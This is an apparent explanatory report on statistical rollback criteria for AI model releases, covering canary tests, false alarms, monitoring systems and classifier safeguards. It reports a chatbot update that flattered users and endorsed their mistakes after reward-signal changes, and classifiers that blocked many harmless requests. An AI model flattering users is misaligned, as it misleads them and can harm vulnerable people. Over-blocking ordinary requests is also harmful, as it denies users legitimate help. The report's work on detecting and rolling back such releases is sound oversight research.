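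In the worked example, the team would roll back if total failures reached 19 by the end of the first day, 34 by the end of the second or 48 by the end of the third. By day 14 the threshold is 207, compared with an average of 140 failures for a sound release and 280 for one with a doubled failure rate. With one check a day, the sequential test catches a doubled rate on the first day about 62% of the time and within two days about 87% of the time. The fixed daily threshold of 20 has almost the same overall false-alarm risk, but the corresponding detection rates are only 53% and 78%. The sequential test does better because it uses the running total, while under the daily threshold 19 failures one day have no effect on the next day's check.

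It also reacts faster to worse faults. A team that checked continuously would catch a doubled rate in a little under a day on average, and a tripled rate in seven or eight hours.

This simple version requires the team to know the old failure rate and to guess how much worse the new one might be. Lindon and Kallus remove the guess by averaging the ratio over many possible changes in the rate, and they also offer a version that compares two groups directly. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, look only at which group each failure comes from, so the team doesn't need to know the old rate. If the canary has 5% of the traffic and is no worse than the control, then 5% of failures should come from the canary, however much traffic varies during the day. If the canary's failure rate has doubled, its share rises to about 9.5%. If a news story leads users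 to ask both models dangerous questions more often, the share shouldn't change much, so this method is safer than comparing a raw count with last month's average.

### Sequential tests at Netflix

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian applied sequential testing to Netflix's software. Their method compares the whole distribution of a measurement in the canary with that in the control, because an average can hide serious harm. One of their measurements is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. A new version could make the longest delays much longer without changing the average, and the customers with slow connections who suffer those delays are the most likely to leave.

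The method draws a band of uncertainty around each version's distribution. The bands narrow as data arrive, with a chosen probability that they contain the true distributions throughout the test. The test detects a difference when the two bands separate at any point. A developer who cares only about increases can test for those alone.

In one real canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the engineers could estimate that the median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and after about 11 seconds the test detected a fall in successful starts. Both tests used a false-alarm limit of 1%. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's existing approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two successes that the method's developers chose to report, so they don't show how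 often it misses a fault.

An AI company also shouldn't expect to detect a rise in failures within seconds. Netflix's customers start videos constantly, while the chatbot in the worked example produces one serious failure every 2.4 hours. No statistical method can detect that this rate has doubled until several failures have happened.

Protecting against false alarms means that some small faults take longer to find. With 1,000 observations and a 5% error limit, the formulas in the Netflix paper give a band about twice as wide as one that is valid for a single look, and it takes roughly four times as much data to make up the difference. In the simulation where the standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, the sequential test raised none, though its limit would have allowed about five. It is therefore stricter than it needs to be in a short test.

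This caution can make sequential testing unpopular. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI developer revising the software that analysed simulated product experiments. The developer turned sequential testing on, then switched it off after a performance report showed far fewer launches. Versions that kept checking daily without sequential testing exceeded the 5% error limit. The developer also wrote a rule that required p-values (the probability of results at least this extreme if there is no real difference) below 0.0004 on days 4 to 13 and below 0.0414 on day 14. These limits sum to 10 × 0.0004 + 0.0414 = 0.0454, just within 5%. A stricter test blocked launches in these experiments, but in a rollback criterion it keeps more releases in place, so a company eager to keep its new model might willingly adopt one.

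In the Netflix method, the developer also chooses in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The canary can pass only when the data show, with the chosen confidence, that the true difference is smaller. Under an ordinary test, a release can pass because there was too little data to find a fault.

### Choosing what to measure

Besides the number of serious failures, a team could track response times, complaints, refusals, factual errors and many other quantities, but each extra metric adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team watched 12 unrelated metrics, each with a 1.4% daily false-alarm rate, a sound release would set off at least one of them on about 16% of days. Over 14 days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 91%. Real metrics tend to move together, which lowers these figures, but the team still has to make each threshold harder to cross or require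 more than one metric to fail before a rollback.

Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems users would notice, then using the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. Every metric needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour, which takes time to work out and goes out of date as the service changes. For an ordinary web service, Google prefers error codes and response times to processor use, because a program can use more processing power without harming users. A noisy metric like processor use may lead engineers to ignore the canary or turn it off.

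Even a seemingly clear metric can mislead. A web server returns a 404 code when it can't find a page, which may happen because the new release is faulty or because somebody posted a mistyped link on a popular forum. Google suggests leaving these codes out of the comparison and having a separate program request a page that is known to exist. An AI developer could similarly send both models a fixed set of dangerous questions each day, in addition to the questions users ask.

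Customer complaints are slower than error codes but can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. Lindon and Kallus describe a rewrite of a streaming company's Android software that was meant to speed up playback and reduce errors but had a bug that crashed playback. Their test detected the resulting rise in support calls almost immediately. Complaints worked well here because people get annoyed when a video won't play, but they would be a poor way to detect flattery, which many users enjoy.

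### Canary size and duration

In the worked example, the canary's 500,000 conversations a day were enough to separate 10 expected failures from 20. With only 10,000 conversations, the team would expect 0.2 failures from a sound release and 0.4 from one with a doubled rate. Most days would have no failures in either case. If the team rolled back after a single failure, it would have an 18% chance of a false alarm and only a 33% chance of catching the doubled rate. If it waited for two, those chances would be about 2% and 6%. The team would need 50 days with this canary to collect as much evidence as the larger one provides in a day.

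A day without failures would also prove very little. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 10,000 conversations is compatible with a rate as high as 30 in 100,000, which is 15 times the old rate. A criterion therefore needs a minimum amount of data as well as a threshold, or a canary that hardly anyone used will pass. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary design for safety-critical machines controlled by AI, deliberately allows a canary that receives no traffic during its test window to go on to full release. This keeps an idle system from blocking updates, but it treats missing evidence as evidence that the update is safe.

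A larger canary detects problems sooner but exposes more people to them. If the rate of serious failures has doubled, a canary of 500,000 conversations causes 10 extra serious failures every day. To limit this harm, Google enlarges the canary in stages and uses different metrics at each. The first stage is small and checks for obvious trouble such as crashes and failed requests. Ten thousand conversations are enough for that, since a defect that broke 20% of them would produce 2,000 failures. Once the release has passed, a larger canary can detect rarer problems. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers can specify that a check should not run in the smallest groups. Checks on groups that were too small had been crossing their thresholds at random.

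The canary also has to last long enough to be representative. Since some faults appear only under heavy traffic, a release tested at three in the morning may fail at noon. But a team that releases daily and wants only one canary at a time can't run each one for a week. If the system works on long tasks, such as encoding a video, the canary must cover at least one complete task. The same should apply to an AI agent that spends eight hours on a programming job, since a one-hour canary would cover only the beginning.

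The team should calculate each metric over a period no longer than the canary. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour. If an unrelated fault causes errors shortly before the canary starts, the hourly figure includes them, and the team blames the new release.

Developers can sometimes get an answer sooner from the same traffic. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses regression adjustment, which accounts for differences between devices that the developer could have predicted before the test. A device that was always slow then adds less noise to the comparison. In data from a streaming canary, the adjustment shortened a sequential test.

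### Harms that a short window misses

A daily threshold can catch a sudden large fault but will often miss a small lasting one. Suppose the new model's failure rate rises from 10 a day to 12. With a daily threshold of 20, the team has about a 26% chance of noticing within 14 days. If it instead rolls back when the fortnight's total reaches 161, the chance rises to about 72%, with a similar false-alarm risk of around 5%. But by then the release has been in use for two weeks and may be hard to revert. A company can use both windows if it divides the false-alarm risk between them, with a high daily threshold for emergencies and a fortnightly threshold that is proportionally closer to the expected total.

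Some harms don't exist on the first day. The standard software example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it until the device runs out and the program crashes. The crash may come after minutes on one device and after hours on another. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, estimate at each moment how many devices would have crashed by then if every device in the test had received the new version. They compare this with the same estimate for the old version. In a real canary that split devices evenly between the versions, the method revealed an increase in crashes almost immediately.

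In a simulated experiment in the same paper, the new version looked better at first because its good outcomes arrived sooner, but the old version eventually overtook it. A sequential test can correctly describe the results so far without being able to predict whether they will last. Lindon and Kallus suggest that in many cases the team should keep watching until every user has been in the test for a period fixed in advance.

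A chatbot could plausibly have this kind of delayed effect. Users might rate a more agreeable model highly in its first week, and only later make bad decisions because it never disagreed with them. The developer could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for comparison for some months after everyone else has moved. This costs money, and it helps only if the developer can measure the later harm.

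Sequential tests that add up all the evidence from the start are slow to detect a fault that appears later. In the worked example, suppose the new model behaves well for five days and its failure rate then doubles, perhaps because users have discovered a new way to misuse it. Because the five good days count in the model's favour, the test would need almost five more days on average to reach the rollback threshold, compared with less than one if the rate had been high from the beginning. Starting a fresh test every day would find the fault faster but would bring back some of the false alarms from repeated checking.

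### Setting thresholds from past releases

The worked example assumed that the failure rate and the share of bad releases were known, but a company has to estimate both from its own history. Google suggests starting with cautious assumptions about the worst case, then adjusting the canary's size and length once the company has records of how often past canaries failed. It also warns against building an elaborate model, since teams can adjust it endlessly with no real benefit.

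KL and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that lets engineers try out a threshold before using it. The tool replays 30 days of minute-by-minute measurements and reports how many known incidents the proposed check would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Engineers found it easier to choose between these concrete results than between abstract measures of accuracy. Over a year in which Meta introduced this tool and several other improvements, its false-positive rate across all services fell from 12.1% to 2.7%, but the figures don't separate the tool's effect from that of the other improvements.

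Most engineers at Meta never changed a new service's default check, so improving the defaults helped more overall than helping individuals write better checks. The defaults include fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate, and engineers can add comparisons with a control group. Comparisons work better for slow faults and for anything that varies with traffic, because the control group is subject to the same daily and weekly changes in traffic.

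AI developers have much less release history than Meta, which can replay a month of changes to thousands of services. An AI developer may release a major model only a few times a year. If one of its last ten releases was bad, the best guess for the prior is 10%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 40%. With costs of 2 and 18, the cost rule gives a threshold of 18 failures if the prior is 1% and 12 if it is 40%. Smaller updates and changes to system prompts would add to the record if the developer measures them in the same way.

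The past may also be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers developed the theory of canary testing for ordinary software and have done little formal work on applying it to models in changing environments. The questions people ask may shift while the canary is running. If the developer retrained the model in response to such a shift, the data that prompted the retraining may have damaged the new version too. The paper varies the window length and rollback margin in experiments instead of using what it calls "fixed operational folklore".

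A threshold will need revising as the service changes. KL and colleagues found that engineers would tune a check correctly and then move on to other work, while the service kept changing until the check no longer measured what they had intended. Companies should make these revisions between releases. A team that decides on day three of a release that its threshold of 18 failures was too strict may be right, but it has just seen 19 and may want a higher threshold to avoid a rollback.

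## False alarms and alert fatigue

A false alarm that only notifies people uses up their attention, and they may respond less carefully to the next one. If a false alarm leads to a rollback, the developer loses revenue and engineering time, and users lose a working version, which may damage their trust. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes both problems at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A false alarm there can delay an urgent change while engineers investigate a fault that the change didn't cause, and engineers who have wasted time this way stop trusting the monitoring.

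### Why rare failures produce mostly false alerts

The earlier calculations for the chatbot canary assumed a detector that never made mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 99% of serious failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Serious failures occur in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, so in 100,000 conversations the detector flags about 2 real failures and 100 harmless conversations. The share of alerts that are real, known as precision, is

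1.98 / (1.98 + 100) ≈ 2%.

With 500,000 conversations a day, the canary produces about 10 real alerts and 500 false ones. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read each flagged conversation, reviewing a day's alerts takes more than 42 hours, a full day's work for at least five people. If the canary is 5% of traffic, reviewing alerts from the whole service would take more than a hundred people.

Catching more failures wouldn't help, because even if the detector caught all of them, only 2% of its alerts would be real. For half its alerts to be real, it would have to flag about 0.002% of harmless conversations, a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

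The company could base its rollback criterion on the number of alerts, without reading them. A sound release would produce about 510 alerts a day and one with a doubled failure rate about 520, but chance alone moves the daily count by 20 or more. A threshold of about 560 alerts would have the same 1.4% daily risk of a false alarm as the earlier threshold of 18 failures, but it would catch a doubled failure rate on about 4% of days, compared with 70% for the perfect detector. The company would need roughly 50 times as much data to make up the difference.

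This also assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often with both models. If the new model mentions medicines a little more often, the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags might rise from 0.1% to 0.104%. That would add 20 alerts a day, twice as many as a doubling of the real failure rate would. So the company probably needs people to read at least a sample of the flagged conversations, and they may be reading less carefully by the five-hundredth.

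### Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospitals have had this problem for years. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes.

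Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded heart traces and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms, because the monitor undercounted heartbeats when the signal was weak. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many true alarms didn't require action either. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, excluding a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment.

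Some of the unnecessary alarms came from unsuitable settings. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the hospital's default limit was 130, so the monitor raised 15,433 high heart rate alarms in six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 but kept the default, much as most engineers at Meta kept the default checks for new services.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded, so their study doesn't show whether the nurses had alert fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that little hospital data supported the idea of alert fatigue. The better evidence came from psychology experiments in which, they report, people quickly learned to ignore frequent false alarms or answer them slowly. In their own video study at a children's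 hospital, nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action.

Bonafide's group then ran a larger study, with 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The nurses responded faster to more serious alarms, taking about 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reports an average of under a minute for the alarms that required action.

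Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, and nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. The researchers suggest that years of needless alarms may slow nurses' responses more than a few hours of frequent alarms. Experienced nurses may also have learned which alarms can safely wait, and these figures don't separate the two explanations. In another hospital's children's unit, nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, and they often found that no further assessment or treatment was necessary, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). When only one alarm in 235 needs action, as in the larger video study, it is sensible for nurses to leave most of them.

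This evidence applies best to the people who would review the chatbot's flagged conversations. They too would see hundreds of alerts a day, although about one in 50 would be real. Their job is harder in one respect, because a nurse can often check an alarm by glancing at the child, while a reviewer has to read the conversation. The monitor also labels suspected lethal rhythms, which helps nurses decide which alarms to answer first. If the detector gives every flagged conversation the same label, reviewers have no similar way to decide which to read first.

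The hospital studies are a weaker guide to how a release manager would behave. The manager may get only a few rollback alerts a month and can spend an hour on each. A manager who confirms an alarm also has to withdraw a release that colleagues want to keep, and a nurse who finds a child in danger has no such reason to hesitate. A manager's slow response could therefore have causes other than fatigue.

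### Alerts based on the error budget

Site reliability engineers try to reduce the number of useless alerts. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* assesses an alerting rule by its precision and three other measures. Recall is the share of significant events that the rule detects. Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive, and reset time is how long it keeps firing after the problem has ended. According to Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, no team can perfect all four without being overwhelmed by alerts.

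For a service with a 99.9% target over 30 days, the obvious rule is to send an alert whenever at least 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. This detects a total outage in under a second, but ten minutes at 0.1% uses only 0.02% of the month's error budget. The rule could produce 144 alerts a day that required no action while the service met its target.

Requiring the error rate to stay high for an hour before the alert fires can reduce false alarms, but a total outage would then go unreported for an hour and use 140% of the month's error budget in that time. The timer also restarts whenever the service recovers, so a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger the alert.

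Google instead recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast the service is using its error budget compared with the rate that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. For this service, a constant 0.1% error rate is a burn rate of 1, and a 1.44% error rate is a burn rate of 14.4. An hour at 14.4 uses 14.4 / 720 = 2% of the budget, since 30 days contain 720 hours. Google suggests these starting points:

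| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Contact the on-call engineer immediately |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Contact the on-call engineer immediately |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | File a ticket for the next working day |

Several rates are necessary because a single threshold can miss a service that is quickly using up its budget. If the only alert required a burn rate above 36 for an hour, a service could run at 35 and exhaust its monthly budget in under a day without alerting anyone. Google also pairs each period with a shorter one, about a twelfth as long. The hourly alert fires only if the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes, so it stops about five minutes after the errors do and engineers don't chase a problem that is already over.

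These alerts work poorly for a canary unless engineers calculate the burn rate from the canary's requests alone. In Google's canary example, a defect makes 20% of the canary's requests fail but raises the service's overall error rate to only 1%, a burn rate of 10. At that rate, the hourly alert never triggers and the six-hour alert takes 3.6 hours to trigger. The burn rate for the canary alone reaches 200 within minutes.

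Burn-rate alerts also work badly when there is little traffic. A service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target is allowed about seven failures in 30 days. One failed request uses 13.9% of that budget and wakes an engineer, possibly for a momentary network fault. Google suggests monitoring several small services as a group, or asking whether one failure matters enough to justify the target. The small chatbot canary described earlier has the same problem.

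If engineers switch off a noisy canary check, as Google warns they may, the developer loses its warnings about bad releases too.

### Gandalf at Microsoft

Microsoft built the Gandalf system to work out which of several hundred daily releases on Azure, if any, was causing a fault. Hardware failures and network glitches are constant at that scale, and a simple monitor can easily attribute them to whichever release is under way.

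Gandalf first looks for faults whose frequency is more than four standard deviations from the level predicted from the previous 30 days. It then compares the time and place of the faults with those of each release. A fault counts against components that engineers updated on that machine shortly beforehand, and in favour of those they updated afterwards, since a release can't cause a fault that came before it. Gandalf also calculates what share of the affected machines had received the release. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases uses the number of machines and customers affected to determine whether to stop the rollout.

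Li and colleagues report that, over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that run customers' programs, with 92.4% precision. They also report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults could have got through without lowering that figure.

Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage those machines. It reported 39 as faulty, of which 2 were sound, and it missed 2 faulty ones. Precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%. Recall on the usual definition was also 37/39, because Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 faulty deployments. Li and colleagues put recall at 99.8%, which matches the share of approved deployments that were sound. A system that approved every deployment would score about 97% on that measure.

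Gandalf's precision is far higher than the chatbot detector's 2% because faults were much more common among the deployments (about 3%) than among the conversations (0.002%). Its false positive rate was slightly worse. Gandalf wrongly flagged about 0.17% of sound deployments, while the chatbot detector was assumed to flag 0.1% of harmless conversations. Alarms about whole releases can therefore be far more trustworthy than alarms about single conversations, even when the detectors are equally accurate.

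Experienced engineers were sceptical of Gandalf at first. In one case, it stopped an update at the canary stage because of faults in a different component. The team believed from past experience that the faults were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. At the next stage, Gandalf stopped the update again for the same reason. This time the team investigated and found that its update had caused the faults. The team had a fix ready by the time customers reported problems.

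Li and colleagues attribute the engineers' later trust partly to the evidence Gandalf provides with each decision, such as which machines failed and how the fault counts changed after the release. Many teams now won't extend a release to another region until Gandalf approves it. This is Microsoft's account of its own system, but it fits the hospital finding that nurses responded quickly when they had reason to think an alarm was serious.

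At Microsoft, teams with few engineers often wanted only true alerts, while teams running critical services insisted on missing nothing. When Azure had to install an urgent update against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on millions of machines, Microsoft tuned Gandalf for very high recall because it had enough engineers to investigate every alert. How much harm a false alarm does, and so the threshold that the cost rule recommends, depends partly on how many people are free to investigate it.

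### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a great many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block some probably harmless requests. This safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic admitted at the time that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

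When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. This amounts to a rollback for one request and is much less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone. However, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that customers using the model through their own programs got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. It also reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Those were benchmark tasks, so the share in everyday use may be very different.

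Later that month, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under US export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Before restoring access, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic hasn't published how many more, so the trade-off is hard to judge. According to Anthropic, the security benefit was modest because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

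Anthropic began by blocking almost every biology request. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its tests the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Much of the burden of the earlier launch had therefore fallen on users with ordinary medical questions.

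A classifier can block fewer requests without becoming more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that programmers using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a change in policy, as Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities, which it used to block.

Users can only report a mistaken block if they know about it. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, initially without telling the users affected. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later apologised, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Anthropic would have received fewer complaints if it had kept the restriction hidden, but it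 needs those complaints to find the classifier's mistakes.

These classifiers act automatically, so a false positive doesn't necessarily take up a reviewer's time. When a case does need review, Anthropic plans to let business customers store the data and, by default, review it themselves. This protects customers' privacy but also moves some of the work of checking false alarms from Anthropic to them.

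### Which cost each remedy reduces

A developer can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Filing a ticket for a slow fault, as Google recommends, saves an engineer from being woken for something that can wait. Pausing a rollout makes needless rollbacks rarer, because the team can resume within hours if the alarm was false. But somebody has to investigate each pause, and the canary's users keep the suspect version in the meantime. The criterion could limit that time by requiring a rollback if nobody has shown within, say, four hours that the alarm was false.

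Requiring a second signal to confirm each alert can reduce both problems. Suppose another detector checks the 510 conversations that the chatbot's detector flags each day, and that it also catches 99% of real failures but passes only 1% of the harmless conversations. Reviewers would then see about 15 alerts a day, 10 of them real. If the failure rate doubled, the total would rise to about 25, a large enough change to use in a rollback criterion. The second check would add a short delay, and the system would miss a few more failures because both detectors have to catch each one.

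That calculation holds only if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. A nurse's harmless question about stopping a drug may well set off both detectors if it sets off one. If the second detector also flagged 20% of the harmless conversations flagged by the first, reviewers would still get about 110 alerts a day, and only 9% would be real. A developer should therefore test the two detectors together before relying on them, and choose signals that differ as much as possible, such as an automated grader and user complaints.

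Unnecessary rollbacks do less harm when they are quick and easy. Google recommends small releases, which are easier to reverse. It also describes blue/green deployment, in which a company keeps the old and new versions running and can switch traffic back immediately. This takes twice the computing resources, which is expensive for a large AI model.

Cheaper rollbacks can also take up more of engineers' attention. In the earlier example, halving the cost of a false alarm lowers the best threshold for a single check from 15 failures to 14, which raises the chance of a false alarm from 8.3% to about 13.6%. Engineers then have about 60% more false alarms to investigate, while the expected cost of needless rollbacks falls by less than a fifth. In return, the chance of detecting a doubled failure rate rises from 90% to 93%.

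Automation saves attention when a decision is urgent. If a program rolls back a release at three in the morning, an engineer can look for the cause later that morning. But automation doesn't prevent needless rollbacks, and may cause more of them, because nobody is there to notice when an alarm makes no sense. It therefore needs either a precise trigger or an action that does little harm when the alarm is false. A program that rolled back the chatbot whenever the original detector flagged a conversation would withdraw a sound release within about three minutes. The same detector could reasonably send individual requests to an older model, because each mistake would give only one user a weaker answer.

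## How AI developers have decided on rollbacks since 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have reversed several changes to their models since 2025 and published accounts of what went wrong. None of those accounts describes a rollback criterion that the company had set before release, though the companies may have had internal criteria that they didn't mention. In the published accounts, people noticed a problem, usually because users complained, and then decided what to do about it.

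### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. Some of the adjustments in the April update concerned reward signals, which score the model's answers during training to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

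OpenAI checked the combined model with sets of test questions, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff, and an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The test questions and the A/B test gave good results. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

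The hands-on testers had doubts about the new version. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The difference matters because managers can overrule vague unease more easily than a report of a fault named in the company's own guidelines.

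OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable figures and the testers' doubts. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The favourable figures were also commercially important. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success by April 2025. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, known internally as HH. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable use of the figure, but the same number was measuring both product quality and business growth, so the company could put growth ahead of quality without realising it.

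OpenAI began releasing its HH update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal figures for two days and had decided by Sunday to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the new version for up to five days, although the prompt change had reduced ChatGPT's flattery before the rollback was complete.

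The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost the March update's improvements in maths, science and coding.

The New York Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how much harm HH did, because HH was in use for only a few days and at least one case began before its release. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI should have been content with GG.

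### Which criteria would have caught it

A rollback criterion based on the figures OpenAI was already collecting would have kept the update in place, because ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily return rates all favoured HH in the A/B test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version.

A criterion based on the rate of sycophantic answers would probably have worked. OpenAI could have run the same grader on conversations from the A/B test, before most users had the update. This was feasible because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and OpenAI was working on its own. Even if OpenAI had started measuring only at the general release, it would have had its first full day of data on Friday 25 April and could have begun the rollback on Saturday, two days before it did. This assumes that HH exceeded the threshold, which seems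 likely given the reaction, but OpenAI hasn't published the rates.

The example chatbot criterion from earlier would have had a weakness here, because it compares the new version only with the one before it. Suppose each update makes the chatbot endorse users' mistakes 1.5 percentage points more often. No update reaches the 2-point threshold, yet after four updates the rate has risen by 6 points. If the fourth update had been worse and triggered a rollback, users would have gone back to the third, which was already 4.5 points above the starting level. This is roughly what happened with GG. A developer could prevent it by adding an absolute limit, as Google does for web services, and requiring a return to the most recent version within that limit.

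A criterion based on complaints might have triggered a rollback on Friday or Saturday, but only after everyone had the update. It would probably have missed GG, which had been in use for about a month without a rollback. Users may complain about flattery mainly when it becomes ridiculous.

OpenAI could also have made the testers' judgment part of a criterion. For example, three experienced testers could read a random sample of conversations from each version without knowing which was which or how either affected usage. If two of them found the new version clearly more sycophantic, the company would roll it back. This rule might well have caught HH, but its rate of false alarms is hard to guess because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

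### What OpenAI changed, and what it wanted next

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or indirect and an A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and possibly let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected its effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

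These changes are sensible, but they all apply before release. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real use helps it find problems, but it did not state what evidence after a release would lead to a rollback. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may produce a better model, but long-term satisfaction can't be measured soon enough to help decide whether to withdraw a model on its second day.

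Pressure to increase usage continued. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less flattering and more likely to challenge delusional thinking. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" (unrelated to Cloudflare's programme of that name). He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Unlike this goal, OpenAI's public commitments on sycophancy had no metric, threshold or deadline.

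By then OpenAI could count at least one kind of serious harm. After GPT-5's release, its safety team studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure the harm the chatbot causes. Comparing a canary with a control would avoid that problem, because both groups would include such people. In a canary of one million users, OpenAI would expect about 700 to show these signs, with a standard deviation of roughly 26 if the cases are independent. A new version that raised the number by 10% would add 70 cases, enough to notice, provided the detector was equally accurate for both versions.

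### The removal and return of GPT-4o

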